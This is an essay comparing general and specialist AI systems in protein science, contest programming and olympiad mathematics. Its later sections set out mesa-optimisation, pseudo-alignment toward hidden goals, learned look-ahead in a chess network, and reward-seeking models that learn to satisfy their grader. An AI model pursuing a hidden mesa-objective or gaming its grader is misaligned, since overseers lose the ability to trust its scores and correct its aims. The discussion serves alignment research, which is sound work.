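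A single subject can include some tasks that favour general systems and others that favour specialists. Finance, for example, includes card payments as well as annual reports. In 2025 the payments company Stripe trained a model on tens of billions of transactions to recognise fraud. Stripe said the model raised the detection rate for attacks using stolen card numbers on its largest customers from 59 to 97 percent. The earlier system was also a specialist, so the result doesn't show that the model beats a chatbot, but a chatbot couldn't have learned these patterns from the public internet.

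Protein science also has questions with very little measured data. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* notes that the UniProt database holds over 250 million protein sequences, and that fewer than 0.1 percent of them have an experimentally established function. That leaves at most about 250,000 examples. Scientific papers contain much more knowledge about function than those labels do, and BioReason-Pro tries to use both sources. Its language model reasons from a specialist model's numerical description of a protein to a likely function, and explains its reasoning so that a biologist can check it.

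Wider knowledge therefore seems to help most where there are few measurements but many explanations. It's harder to say whether it helps in the way Yudkowsky described, by letting the general system identify causes that the specialist left out, because most of these tests give every system the same question and facts. A fairer test of his mechanism would let each system choose what to look up. For example, a general model and a credit-scoring program could forecast which small firms will default over the next year, with the general model free to look up local news, court records and weather reports.

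### Training a general model on proteins

A developer can also train a general model on the specialist's data. OpenAI did this with GPT-4b micro, which it developed with the longevity company Retro Biosciences and described in 2025. OpenAI started with a scaled-down version of its general model GPT-4o and trained it mostly on protein sequences, along with biological text and tokenized structures. OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences* explains that many of the sequences came with extra information about their function and evolutionary relatives. The model could use prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, and its results kept improving as prompts got longer.

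Retro used it to redesign two of the Yamanaka factors, proteins that can turn ordinary adult cells back into stem cells. The natural versions convert fewer than one cell in a thousand. In laboratory cells, the redesigned versions produced signs of conversion more than 50 times as strong. For one factor, SOX2, over 30 percent of the model's suggestions beat the natural protein in an initial test, though they differed from it by more than 100 amino acids on average.

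OpenAI cautioned that computer tests of protein models are often a poor guide to their practical value, so the laboratory result matters most. It shows that a model that started as a general one can become a very useful protein specialist. To find out how much the general starting point helped, OpenAI would have to train a model of the same size on the same protein data, starting from random parameters, and have Retro test its designs too.

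GPT-4b micro only had to be good at biology, whereas *Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to add protein folding to a general model and keep it general. The researchers trained a Qwen language model to decide when a question needs a protein structure. The model then passes its internal description of the protein to part of SimpleFold, which turns that description into coordinates. The system can fold single chains, although it scored lower on long ones than the models it was compared with. Early results also show that the model lost some general ability. Its accuracy on 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 77.4 to 70.3 percent, which is about 25 more wrong answers.

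This is the kind of negative transfer that Goldfeder and colleagues expected from a system that has to fold proteins and also fold laundry. The problem may be temporary, since the Calpha team hasn't yet tried everything that might prevent it. Mixing more ordinary text into the protein training would be an obvious remedy, and a larger model would have more capacity for both text and proteins.

OpenAI took a less drastic approach with GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model specialised for biology and drug research that it released to selected customers in April 2026. The model still works in ordinary language, reads papers and uses scientific databases. It scored 75.1 percent on BixBench, which tests how well models analyse real biological datasets by writing and running code, while the general GPT-5.4 scored 73.2 percent. On the original 296-question version of BixBench, that difference would be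 five or six questions.

GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on BixBench, but its lead was small compared with the differences between general models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.0 percent, 18 points below GPT-5.4. BixBench mostly tests programming, statistics and careful reading, which GPT-5.4 had already learned from many other subjects, so training in biology could add little. OpenAI also reported that in a test by the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, GPT-Rosalind's best submissions on a prediction task ranked around the 95th percentile of human experts. Without GPT-5.4's result on the same task, it isn't clear how much of that came from specialising.

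## General reasoning against purpose-built systems in programming and mathematics

Programming and mathematics suit reinforcement learning because a computer can test a program in seconds and proof-checking software can verify a mathematical argument step by step. A biologist, by contrast, may wait weeks to learn whether a designed protein binds its target. Companies have used reinforcement learning to train both specialists and general models in programming and mathematics. Both fields also hold yearly contests with new problems, so researchers can see how long a specialist's lead lasts.

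Some of these specialist systems owe much of their strength to procedures designed by engineers who know how a contest works. The engineers can decide how many answers a model should generate, how to test them and which ones to submit. A general model that reasons well enough might work out such a procedure itself, which is roughly what Sutton's bitter lesson would predict.

### From o1-ioi to o3

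In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode generated up to a million programs for a contest problem and used hand-written rules to choose ten of them. OpenAI took a similar approach two years later with o1-ioi, a version of its general reasoning model o1 that it specialised for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi with o1 and o1's successor, o3, which is also a general reasoning model.

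OpenAI trained o1 further with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and taught it the olympiad's answer format. Each olympiad problem consists of subtasks that carry separate points, and a contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem. The resulting model, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, so the engineers wrote a procedure to choose which ones to submit.

The procedure began by clustering the candidate programs. The model wrote small programs that generated random test inputs, and others that checked whether those inputs obeyed the rules of the problem. The procedure then ran every candidate on 256 inputs and grouped the candidates whose outputs matched on all of them. Suppose only 20 of 10,000 candidates are right, and the candidates fall into 40 clusters. Fifty random submissions would include a right answer about one time in ten, but submitting one candidate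 from each cluster would almost certainly include a right answer.

The next step, reranking, ordered the clusters. Each program got a score based on a learned estimate of its quality, its errors on the generated inputs, and whether it failed the examples given in the problem. A cluster's score was the average of its programs' scores, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from it. The engineers tuned the weights by replaying earlier olympiads.

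OpenAI also tested the systems on past contests from Codeforces, a website where programmers compete for ratings that work much like chess ratings:

| System | Rating | Percentile of human competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1 with extra coding training | 1807 | 93rd |
| The same, discarding programs that fail the printed examples | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with its full procedure | 2214 | 98th |
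| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialisation added 541 points to o1's rating. More than half of that came from the crudest step, discarding programs that failed the examples given in the problem.

At the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Choosing 50 submissions per problem at random would have averaged 156 points, so the selection procedure added nearly 60. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold, because the model had often written a good program that the procedure failed to pick.

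OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, which scored 395.64 with the usual 50 submissions. OpenAI used a much simpler selection rule this time. It generated 1,024 answers to each problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. o3 now did some of the checking in its own reasoning. When a fast solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a slow but simple program as well and compared the two on small inputs, a step no engineer had written for it.

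This is good evidence that a stronger model needs less hand-built procedure, but much weaker evidence that generality beats specialisation, because OpenAI gave o3 more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi and trained it on code too. The version of o3 that took the olympiad also had fresher training data than the one in the Codeforces test, although its data still ended before the contest. o3 may simply have been trained on more programming than o1-ioi. A cleaner test would have given o3 the extra coding training and clustering procedure that o1-ioi had, to see whether they still helped.

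The improvement extended beyond contests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair, o3 beat o1 by 22.8 percentage points, and neither model used a procedure specialised for the test.

### Nvidia's contest specialists

The most impressive specialist result came a year and a half later. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes how a team at Nvidia collected 22,000 contest problems and used them to specialise two of the company's general models. The smaller, Nemotron-3-Nano, has 30 billion parameters. On single attempts at the 2025 olympiad's problems, it earned 21.7 percent of the points before this training and 48.5 percent after it. It outscored Nvidia's unspecialised Nemotron-3-Ultra, which is 18 times as large and earned 45.5 percent.

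Focused training can evidently make up for a large difference in size. But GLM-5.2, a general model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 66.0 percent on the same test, and two general DeepSeek models also beat the specialised Nano.

The specialists had also gained most of their ability from general models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated 1.2 million worked solutions, and training Nano to imitate them was enough to bring its score to 46.7 percent. Reinforcement learning then added less than two points. Without the worked solutions, reinforcement learning improved the original Nano from 21.7 to 24.9 percent in 30 training steps.

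The larger model, Ultra, learned from DeepSeek-V4-Flash in one version and from GLM-5.2 in another. The last column below works out how much of the distance between student and teacher the training covered:

| Student and teacher | Student before | Student after imitation | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21.7% | 46.7% | 55.3% | 74% |
| Ultra, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.5% | 50.7% | 55.3% | 53% |
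| Ultra, GLM-5.2 | 45.5% | 59.4% | 66.0% | 68% |

In each case the student closed between half and three quarters of the gap but stayed below its teacher. If that is typical, specialising by imitation is an efficient way to get closer to the best general model, but it offers little to the best general model itself, which has no better model to copy. A student can outscore its teacher, though. On LiveCodeBench Pro, another set of contest problems, the finished Nano scored 71.6 percent and its teacher 69.5.

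For the 2026 olympiad, the team used the version of Ultra that had learned from GLM-5.2, with a procedure called GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, the model wrote 200 programs for a problem, and the procedure submitted ten that differed as much as possible. It then showed the model the points earned on each subtask and three of the earlier programs, and asked for improvements. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs. Because the number of programs mattered so much, the team ran a compressed copy of the model that earned only 52.8 percent on single attempts but was 3.7 times as fast.

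The system took the problems during the contest, before they were public, with the same time limit and number of submissions as the students and no internet access. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human scored 498.27. The system used up to 760 of Nvidia's newest processors, and the olympiad's organisers didn't supervise the run.

Hand-built procedure still helped substantially in 2026. On the 2025 problems, GenCorrect raised the score of a version of Ultra from 304 points to 502, a much larger gain than the same model got from its specialised training. The expanded last round, the most elaborate part of the procedure, may have mattered little, since five later runs without it on the 2026 problems averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8.

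The result doesn't show whether the specialist was better than a general model, because GLM-5.2 wasn't tested with both GenCorrect and the same hardware. GLM-5.2 did much better than the compressed specialist on single attempts, so it might well have won under those conditions, unless it ran so slowly that it could make far fewer attempts.

A similar doubt applies to *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), in which a specialised version of a 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model beat OpenAI's general GPT-5 on 456 hard contest problems. The specialised model made 16 parallel attempts at each problem, each with up to 16 rounds of writing, checking and revising. This took an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem, about as much text as 60 novels. GPT-5 was run without this procedure and was by then eight months old.

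### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

The International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each, and most of the points are for the proof. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the two specialist systems that the company entered that year.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a Lean proof follows from what came before, so no referee has to search for gaps. The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 in Lean if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a hard claim into a trivial or false one.

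DeepMind fine-tuned its general model Gemini to translate about a million problems into Lean as practice material for AlphaProof. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the translations by searching through possible steps. Whenever Lean verified a proof, training strengthened the choices that had led to it, much as AlphaZero had learned from winning at chess. The training continued during the olympiad, when AlphaProof practised on variations of the contest problems until it found a full solution. Training on variations of a single problem is a very narrow form of specialisation.

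AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a program that derives consequences by fixed rules. The language model, which DeepMind trained on artificial geometry problems, suggests additions to the diagram that might help. On the 2024 geometry problem, the system added one new point, which created several pairs of similar triangles, and finished the proof within 19 seconds of receiving the formal statement.

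Together the two specialists solved four of the six problems, including one that only five students solved. They scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. They had important advantages over the students. People translated the problems into formal language for them, and some solutions took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

### General models at the mathematics olympiad

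A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold, with language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) concluded from this that general models can outperform ones "hand-tuned for specific tasks". Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote in a thread quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that his company's entry "isn't an IMO-specific model".

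The models did have some specialised preparation, however. In another post, Willison quotes Google as saying that it gave its entry, a version of Gemini called Deep Think, extra training on theorem-proving data, along with a collection of high-quality solutions and some general hints about olympiad problems. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that a three-person team at OpenAI had decided a few months earlier to use the olympiad's problems to train a model that could work on proofs for hours.

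Aristotle, a specialist system that combines general language models with components built for proving theorems in Lean, also reached the gold standard in 2025. General models had therefore overtaken the previous year's specialists but not clearly the current ones.

The 2026 maths olympiad could no longer show whether general or specialist AI systems were better, because both kinds got full marks. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, the lightest in a family of models from the Chinese social media company RedNote, earned all 42 points. *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (AFP, 2026) adds that Huawei also announced a perfect score, and that only seven of the 666 students achieved one. The investor Deedy Das informally tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot alongside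 a system from Axiom Math, a start-up that specialises in formal proofs, and all four scored 42.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Writing a whole proof in Lean is harder for a general model than writing it in English, and here specialists kept an advantage for longer. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) built a proving system around Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no further training, and compared it with several rivals on 60 olympiad-style problems stated in Lean:

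| System | Kind | Problems solved out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 128 attempts | Specialised model | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 128 attempts | General model alone | 7 |
| Aristotle, two attempts | General and specialised parts | 29 |
| LEAP, two attempts | General model in a hand-built procedure | 42 |

LEAP first has Gemini sketch a proof in English, translate it into Lean and correct it using Lean's error messages. If that fails, Gemini proposes smaller statements, called lemmas, that would together imply the result. Lean checks that implication, and LEAP repeats the process on each lemma. Proved lemmas go into a shared store, so that other parts of the proof can use them. Without that store, LEAP solved 34 problems.

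Lean can't determine whether a lemma is easier than the original problem, so LEAP also has Gemini review each plan. When Kung and colleagues removed the review on one hard problem, the system proposed a lemma identical to the statement it was trying to prove, then looped until its budget ran out.

Gemini's breadth did seem to help it correct mistakes. It solved 36.6 percent of the easier half of the problems in one attempt with up to 20 corrections, compared with 20.0 percent in 128 separate attempts. Goedel-Prover, which specialises in writing Lean, fell from 10.0 percent with separate attempts to 6.6 percent with corrections. Its training seems to have weakened its ability to use feedback and tools, but a small number of examples may be enough to repair this. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) gave Goedel-Prover as few as 100 examples of working with Lean's tools, and the model then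 searched for useful theorems in about 99 percent of its answers.

In *LEAP*, a general model beat specialised models, but mostly because of a hand-built procedure. A simpler procedure might do nearly as well. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) found that a general model with a basic loop of attempts and corrections beat models tuned for the domain and came close to matching much more elaborate systems.

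Geometry was an exception. LEAP solved only two of the 14 geometry problems, and no other system in the comparison did better, because olympiad geometry is awkward to express in Lean. AlphaGeometry 2, which uses a formal language made for geometry, could solve 83 percent of the olympiad geometry problems of the previous 25 years. General models have since solved such problems in English, so the specialist now leads only in proofs that a machine can check.

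A later experiment let a general agent use a specialist. In *AIProver*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) further trained an open model that was already good at Lean. Between rounds of training, a coding agent rewrote the software around the model and kept the changes that raised its score. The test contained 771 theorems with proofs in English, and a system succeeded on a theorem if at least one of its four attempts gave a complete Lean proof of the right theorem. AIProver succeeded on 36.7 percent and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on 41.9 percent. When Claude Code did the planning and AIProver wrote the Lean, they succeeded on 79.8 percent.

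Most of that improvement didn't require a specialised model. Claude Code reached 72.5 percent with Numina-Lean-Agent, a set of Lean tools and procedures for general models. AIProver's extra training and software added seven percentage points and reduced the cost of an attempt from $2.03 to $1.55.

### Who solved the open problems

Olympiad problems have known answers, and organizers choose ones that students can solve in a few hours. Open problems are a stronger test of ability, but companies often publish less about the systems that solve them.

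The clearest case concerns nine of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AlphaProof Nexus solved them first, using general language models for informal reasoning and specialised ones for the steps in Lean. Kung and colleagues then gave the same problems to LEAP, which proved them all with Gemini 3.1 Pro and no specialised model. LEAP had no reference proofs and couldn't search the web.

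Lean showed the system which steps had failed and checked the finished proofs, so they could be trusted without a referee. People had already written the formal statements, so neither system could go wrong by mistranslating a problem. The nine problems were the ones AlphaProof Nexus had solved from a larger collection. LEAP's success shows that the specialised parts weren't necessary for those nine, but it doesn't show that LEAP would have solved as many problems from the whole collection.

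Axiom Math's AxiomProver is a purpose-built system, though it may well include general models. wal.sh's *AxiomProver* (2026) describes it as a team of agents that solved four open problems in early 2026 and proved the results in Lean. By May, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), five journals had accepted its proofs, in articles written by people. AxiomProver translates the English problem into Lean itself, so although Lean guarantees the proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that it proves the intended statement. Jana and colleagues cite a test in which the best agent's translations of research-level statements passed Lean's checks 61.8 percent of the time but had the right meaning only 11.2 percent of the time.

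AxiomProver had also been early to solve all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver solved eight of them within the exam time. By June 2026, LEAP and Numina-Lean-Agent had also solved all 12, using general models. LEAP took 822 minutes in total and AxiomProver took 2,682, but they ran on different models and hardware.

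OpenAI's 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, is harder to classify. According to Jana and colleagues, the company reportedly used an internal model that the public can't try. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI trained that model, so they can't tell how much of the success came from general reasoning.

### How long a specialist's lead lasts

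In both programming and mathematics, a general model soon overtook a famous specialist. o3's programming olympiad score appeared about five months after o1-ioi competed, and general models passed the mathematical olympiad score of AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 within a year. In the AIProver test, Claude Code scored 14.8 percent with Claude Opus 4.7, far below AIProver's 36.7 percent, but overtook it with 41.9 percent when using Claude Opus 5.

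One explanation is that better general reasoning makes specialised training unnecessary, which would mean that breadth itself helps. Another is that the makers of general models train them the way specialists are trained. OpenAI trained o3 on programming, for example, and Google trained Gemini Deep Think to prove theorems. In that case, much of the skill still comes from concentrated practice, and the results imply only that being able to do other things does a model little harm.

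To separate the effect of general reasoning from that of practice on contest problems, a company could train two copies of its next general model and leave contest problems out of one. If that copy still beat last year's programming specialist, general reasoning would explain the win. The experiments on transfer suggest that the copy would lose some of its advantage, since practice in other domains usually helped less than practice in the target domain.

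The pattern also looks weaker for hand-built procedures than for trained models. Jana and colleagues tested OpenGauss, another set of Lean procedures, with two generations of Claude. It raised Claude Code's success rate from 14.8 to 27.4 percent with the older model and from 41.9 to 54.3 percent with the newer one. Both models gained about 12.5 points, although the newer one's success rate without OpenGauss was almost three times as high. With OpenAI's Codex, OpenGauss slightly hurt the older model and helped the newer one. If general reasoning were steadily replacing hand-built procedures, OpenGauss should have helped the newer models less than the older ones.

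No general model has caught up with specialized chess engines. Unlike chess, programming contests and olympiads set new problems in ordinary language every year, so a system has to understand something new each time. Specialist systems in programming and mathematics may therefore lead only temporarily, while those in closed games keep their lead much longer.

The reading would be doubtful if a contest specialist stayed ahead through two or three generations of general models that had the same procedures and computing budget, or if specialising the newest general model kept producing as large a gain as specialising its predecessors did. The most recently specialised system would then lead, and each new general model would only give specialists a better starting point. Nvidia's system could provide the first such test at the 2027 informatics olympiad, if its makers also run the best general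 model of the day on the same processors.

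## Whether training on many tasks produces an optimiser inside the model

Developers keep training general models on a wider range of problems. Some researchers argue that a model that has to handle enough different tasks may stop relying on learned shortcuts and start searching for answers itself, possibly in pursuit of a goal that nobody gave it. Hubinger and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument.

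### Two optimisers and a red door

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on how it works, and its behaviour alone can't show whether it is one. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer compared the ways of doing so.

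Training a neural network is a search for parameters that score well on the training examples. Hubinger and colleagues therefore call the training process the base optimiser, and the score it uses the base objective. The trained network may only apply learned rules, or it could run a search of its own, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the plan with the best predicted result. In that case it is a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* is Greek for "below"), and the objective it uses to choose is its mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network and doesn't imply that there is a separate agent inside it.

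Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Training favours any mesa-objective that leads to good scores, and several may do so equally well. Suppose an AI learns to find its way through mazes and earns a point whenever it reaches a door. In training, every door is red, so an AI that heads for doors and an AI that heads for anything red would earn the same points. If the programmers then put the AI in a maze with a blue door and a red armchair, it might go to the door, or it might navigate just as skilfully to the armchair.

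Hubinger and colleagues call the AI robustly aligned if it goes to the door in mazes like this too, and pseudo-aligned if its objective matches the base objective only in the training mazes. Making the two objectives match is the inner alignment problem. Programmers also face an outer alignment problem, which is to choose a base objective that captures what they want.

Evolution provides an analogy. It selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but most people don't care how common their genes are, and many decide not to have children. They use the planning ability evolution gave them to pursue other goals. Hubinger and colleagues call this analogy evocative but say it wouldn't survive intense scrutiny, and they base their case on a simple mathematical model instead.

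### How variety could favour search

The theoretical model measures optimisation in bits. Each bit halves the number of candidate strategies, so picking one out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Guaranteeing good performance requires ruling out enough of the bad strategies. Training can do this in advance, or the trained model can do it when it faces the task.

Let *P* be the number of bits that training can supply, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The system has to handle *N* tasks, each needing a completely different strategy. Let *x* be the number of bits that the model's own search contributes to a task, and let *f*(*x*) be the number of bits training needs to produce that search.

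The rest of the budget, *P* − *f*(*x*), goes into ready-made strategies. The tasks share nothing, so each one gets only an *N*th of it. But the search can work on whichever task comes up, and it contributes all *x* bits every time. The total for each task is therefore

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training finds the value of *x* that maximises this total while keeping *f*(*x*) at or below *P*.

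They don't say what *f* looks like. Suppose that *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², so that each improvement in search costs more than the one before. Raising *x* slightly then costs each task 2*x*/*N* bits of ready-made strategy for every bit of search it gains. The exchange is worthwhile until 2*x*/*N* reaches 1, which makes the best *x* equal to *N*/2 if the budget allows it:

| Number of tasks | Bits from the model's own search | Bits from ready-made strategies | Total per task |
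|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 999.75 | 1,000.25 |
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 7.5 | 32.5 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 |

With 100 tasks, the best *x* would be 50, but that would require 2,500 bits. Using the whole 1,000-bit budget for search gives an *x* of √1000, or about 31.6 bits, and leaves nothing for ready-made strategies.

The change from strategies to search can be abrupt. If each bit of search always required 20 bits of training, the best choice would be to use none of the training budget on search with fewer than 20 tasks, and all of it with more than 20.

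Hubinger and colleagues see the same pattern in nature. A plant relies on responses fixed by evolution, which have to be simple because they must work in every environment the species encounters. An animal with a nervous system can work out what to do from its current surroundings. The pattern has big exceptions, though, such as bacteria, which live almost everywhere without nervous systems.

### A specialist with the same budget

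A specialist with one task gets about 1,000 bits for it, nearly ten times as many as a general system with the same budget gets for each of ten tasks. Search narrows this gap, since without it a general system with 100 tasks would get only ten bits for each. But the general system still loses by a wide margin. The model therefore gives a reason to expect inner search in systems with varied training, but not to expect those systems to beat specialists on an equal budget.

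In the model, a general system can catch up with the specialists if it uses more bits. To match them at ten tasks, it would need 9,978 bits, slightly fewer than the 10,000 or so that ten specialists would use between them. At 1,000 tasks it would need about 750,000 bits instead of a million, and at 2,000 tasks about a million instead of two million. After that, it needs almost no additional bits for each extra task, because the search alone supplies about 1,000 bits on any task.

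These savings all assume that the same search works equally well on every task. The tasks share search, just as they share hidden subproblems in Yudkowsky's argument, and the general system benefits from this sharing only when there are very many tasks or the budget is very large.

What counts as one task is also unclear. Hubinger and colleagues admit that their definition of *N* is vague, because an environment can be varied at one level and uniform at another. Chess is a single domain, but almost every game includes a position that is unfamiliar to the program. If each kind of position needed its own strategy, a chess specialist would belong near the bottom of the table.

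### One maze, one short program

Inner search could also arise without much variety in the tasks. Hubinger and colleagues expect almost any training process to favour simple solutions to some degree, for example because engineers penalise complicated ones or design a network so that many parts share the same parameters. That could lead to search, because a search procedure can be a very compact way to produce complicated behaviour.

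Listing the correct turns in a maze with 10,000 left-or-right choices takes 10,000 bits, while a program that can solve any maze might take 2,000. If training strongly favours short programs, it may therefore produce a general maze-solver even when it uses only one maze. The general program's size advantage should be greatest in games like chess and Go, where one short method works in a vast number of positions, and it disappears if the data is random noise.

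A limit on running time would push training back towards ready-made rules. Evolution was also under pressure to compress the brain's design. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so evolution couldn't specify them one by one. AI training doesn't face that pressure because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, it sets each parameter directly. The success of the human brain may therefore be weak evidence of what training will produce.

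Training may not be able to produce a search procedure even when one would score well, because most training works by small improvements and a partly built procedure may score no better than none. Hubinger and colleagues thought that the ability to save intermediate results would make inner search more likely, because it gives a system more time to finish its calculations. Today's reasoning models have this ability.

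Human data might encourage search for another reason. People plan, so a model that predicts what they will do may have to reproduce some of their planning, and it could then use the same mechanism to make its own plans. This is speculative, but if it's right, a model trained on novels and court judgments would be more likely to learn to search than one trained on equally varied pictures of galaxies.

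### What the model leaves out

In the formula, *f*(*x*), the training effort needed to learn to search, is roughly the same whatever the tasks are. A commenter in the online discussion of the paper called this "blatantly false", because a useful search has to build in what the model has already learned about a domain. How hard it is to search also depends heavily on the problem. The conference timetable, for example, became much harder once a demand could mention three talks.

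Hubinger and colleagues replied that the difficulty of learning to search would vary somewhat between tasks, but less than the amount of search each task needs. The commenter had the opposite intuition, and neither side offered evidence.

Who is right makes a large difference. Suppose that, besides the *x*² bits, the search needs 15 bits of training for every task, to learn what the options are and what they lead to. With 50 tasks, that uses 750 of the 1,000 bits. The other 250 give a search worth 15.8 bits per task, whereas using all 1,000 on ready-made strategies would give 20. With these numbers, learning to search would not be worthwhile for any number of tasks.

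Rohin Shah expected training to produce systems that could apply broad abilities in fairly new domains, but he thought they might not have an objective separate from those abilities. People don't seem to work that way. Someone may want a family for years and then decide to devote their life to public service, and it would be hard to name a single objective they had pursued throughout.

Such a system might be more dangerous, since its aims could change after its developers had tested it, and Shah didn't claim that it would be safer. But his objection weakens the argument that varied training leads to search, and search to a fixed hidden goal. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they assume search gives a system coherent objectives, and that it isn't clear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

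### From memorising to a general method

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues published a theory of mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a model that is itself an optimiser. They offered no experiments because they expected this mainly in more advanced systems. Later experiments can test part of the theory by checking whether more varied training tasks change the kind of solution that training finds.

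In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained small versions of the networks used in language models. Each training example was a list of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden rule with some random noise, and the network had to predict the next output. The researchers varied the number of different rules but kept the total number of examples at about 128 million.

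The task is a bit like working out a taxi firm's prices from past fares. Suppose a town has two firms, one charging about £2 a mile and the other about £3, with small differences for traffic. A ten-mile trip cost £24. A network that has memorised both firms' prices would identify the cheaper firm as the more likely one and predict about £10 for five miles. A network using a general method, with no memorised prices, would divide £24 by ten to get £2.40 a mile and predict £12. Memorising works better as long as the town has only those two firms, but the general method works better if a new firm opens and charges £2.40 a mile.

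With up to about 64 training rules, the real networks memorised. They predicted those rules about as well as any method could but failed on new ones. With far more training rules, they learned a general method that also worked on new rules. In a set of smaller networks, this change came at around 2,900 rules. Above that number, they learned in much the same way as networks that never saw the same rule twice. Training four times as long made little difference to this threshold.

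The results also bear on whether a general system beats a specialist in the specialist's own domain. The ideal method for the training rules would take into account that there are a limited number of them. According to Raventós and colleagues, the networks could handle unfamiliar rules only because they departed from that ideal. This made them less accurate on familiar rules, though the loss is probably tiny when there are thousands of rules.

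This is good evidence that variety favours methods that work out the answer when the question arrives, as the formula predicts. It's weaker evidence that variety favours search. Standard formulas can calculate the best-fitting rule directly, so the networks may have learned a calculation that never compares alternatives. There is also no sign that they had an objective that could differ from the training objective.

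### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Clearer evidence of something like search comes from a specialist chess system. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the Leela network that suggests moves has learned to look ahead, or just recognises moves that tend to be good. Nobody programmed this network to look ahead, because Leela's hand-written search normally does that.

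The researchers chose puzzles with one best line of play that are hard to solve without thinking about later moves. Interfering with the network's internal data about the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the move it chose. Suppose White gives up a knight, Black has to capture it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. If the network only recognised promising knight moves, interfering with its data about the rook's final square shouldn't matter much.

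Jenner and colleagues also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones. They trained a simple program, called a probe, to predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal data. In positions where Leela found a single best line, the probe was right 92 percent of the time. A probe might only pick up a coincidental pattern, so the interference experiments are stronger evidence that the network uses this information.

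A follow-up paper, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and seems to consider more than one line of play. Both findings make its behaviour look more like search, but how far it looks ahead varies a lot from position to position.

Looking ahead doesn't always determine the move, either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles whose solutions the network seems to find and then "forget", and concluded that learned preferences for certain kinds of move can override the look-ahead. A network can therefore contain something like a search without acting on the result. Anyone worried about mesa-optimisers would need to know not only whether a model contains a search, but also when that search controls what the model does.

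Hubinger and colleagues suggested that developers might make mesa-optimisers less likely by restricting the tasks each system trains on, perhaps by building many narrow services as Drexler proposed. This may not be enough, because Leela's network trained only on chess and still learned to look ahead. Chess positions are varied enough, and have enough in common, for looking ahead to be useful. To prevent inner search, developers might also have to limit the variety within a domain, which would rule out many of the specialists people most want.

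Task restriction could still limit the damage, for much the same reason von Wendt gave for trusting AlphaFold. Leela's network selects only among chess moves, and nothing in its training gave it a way to represent bank accounts or people.

### Learning what the grader wants

Recent research on advanced models has shifted from search in general to reward-seeking, one objective that a model might adopt. During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores the model's attempts. The model may learn to do the task well, or it may learn reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and doing that.

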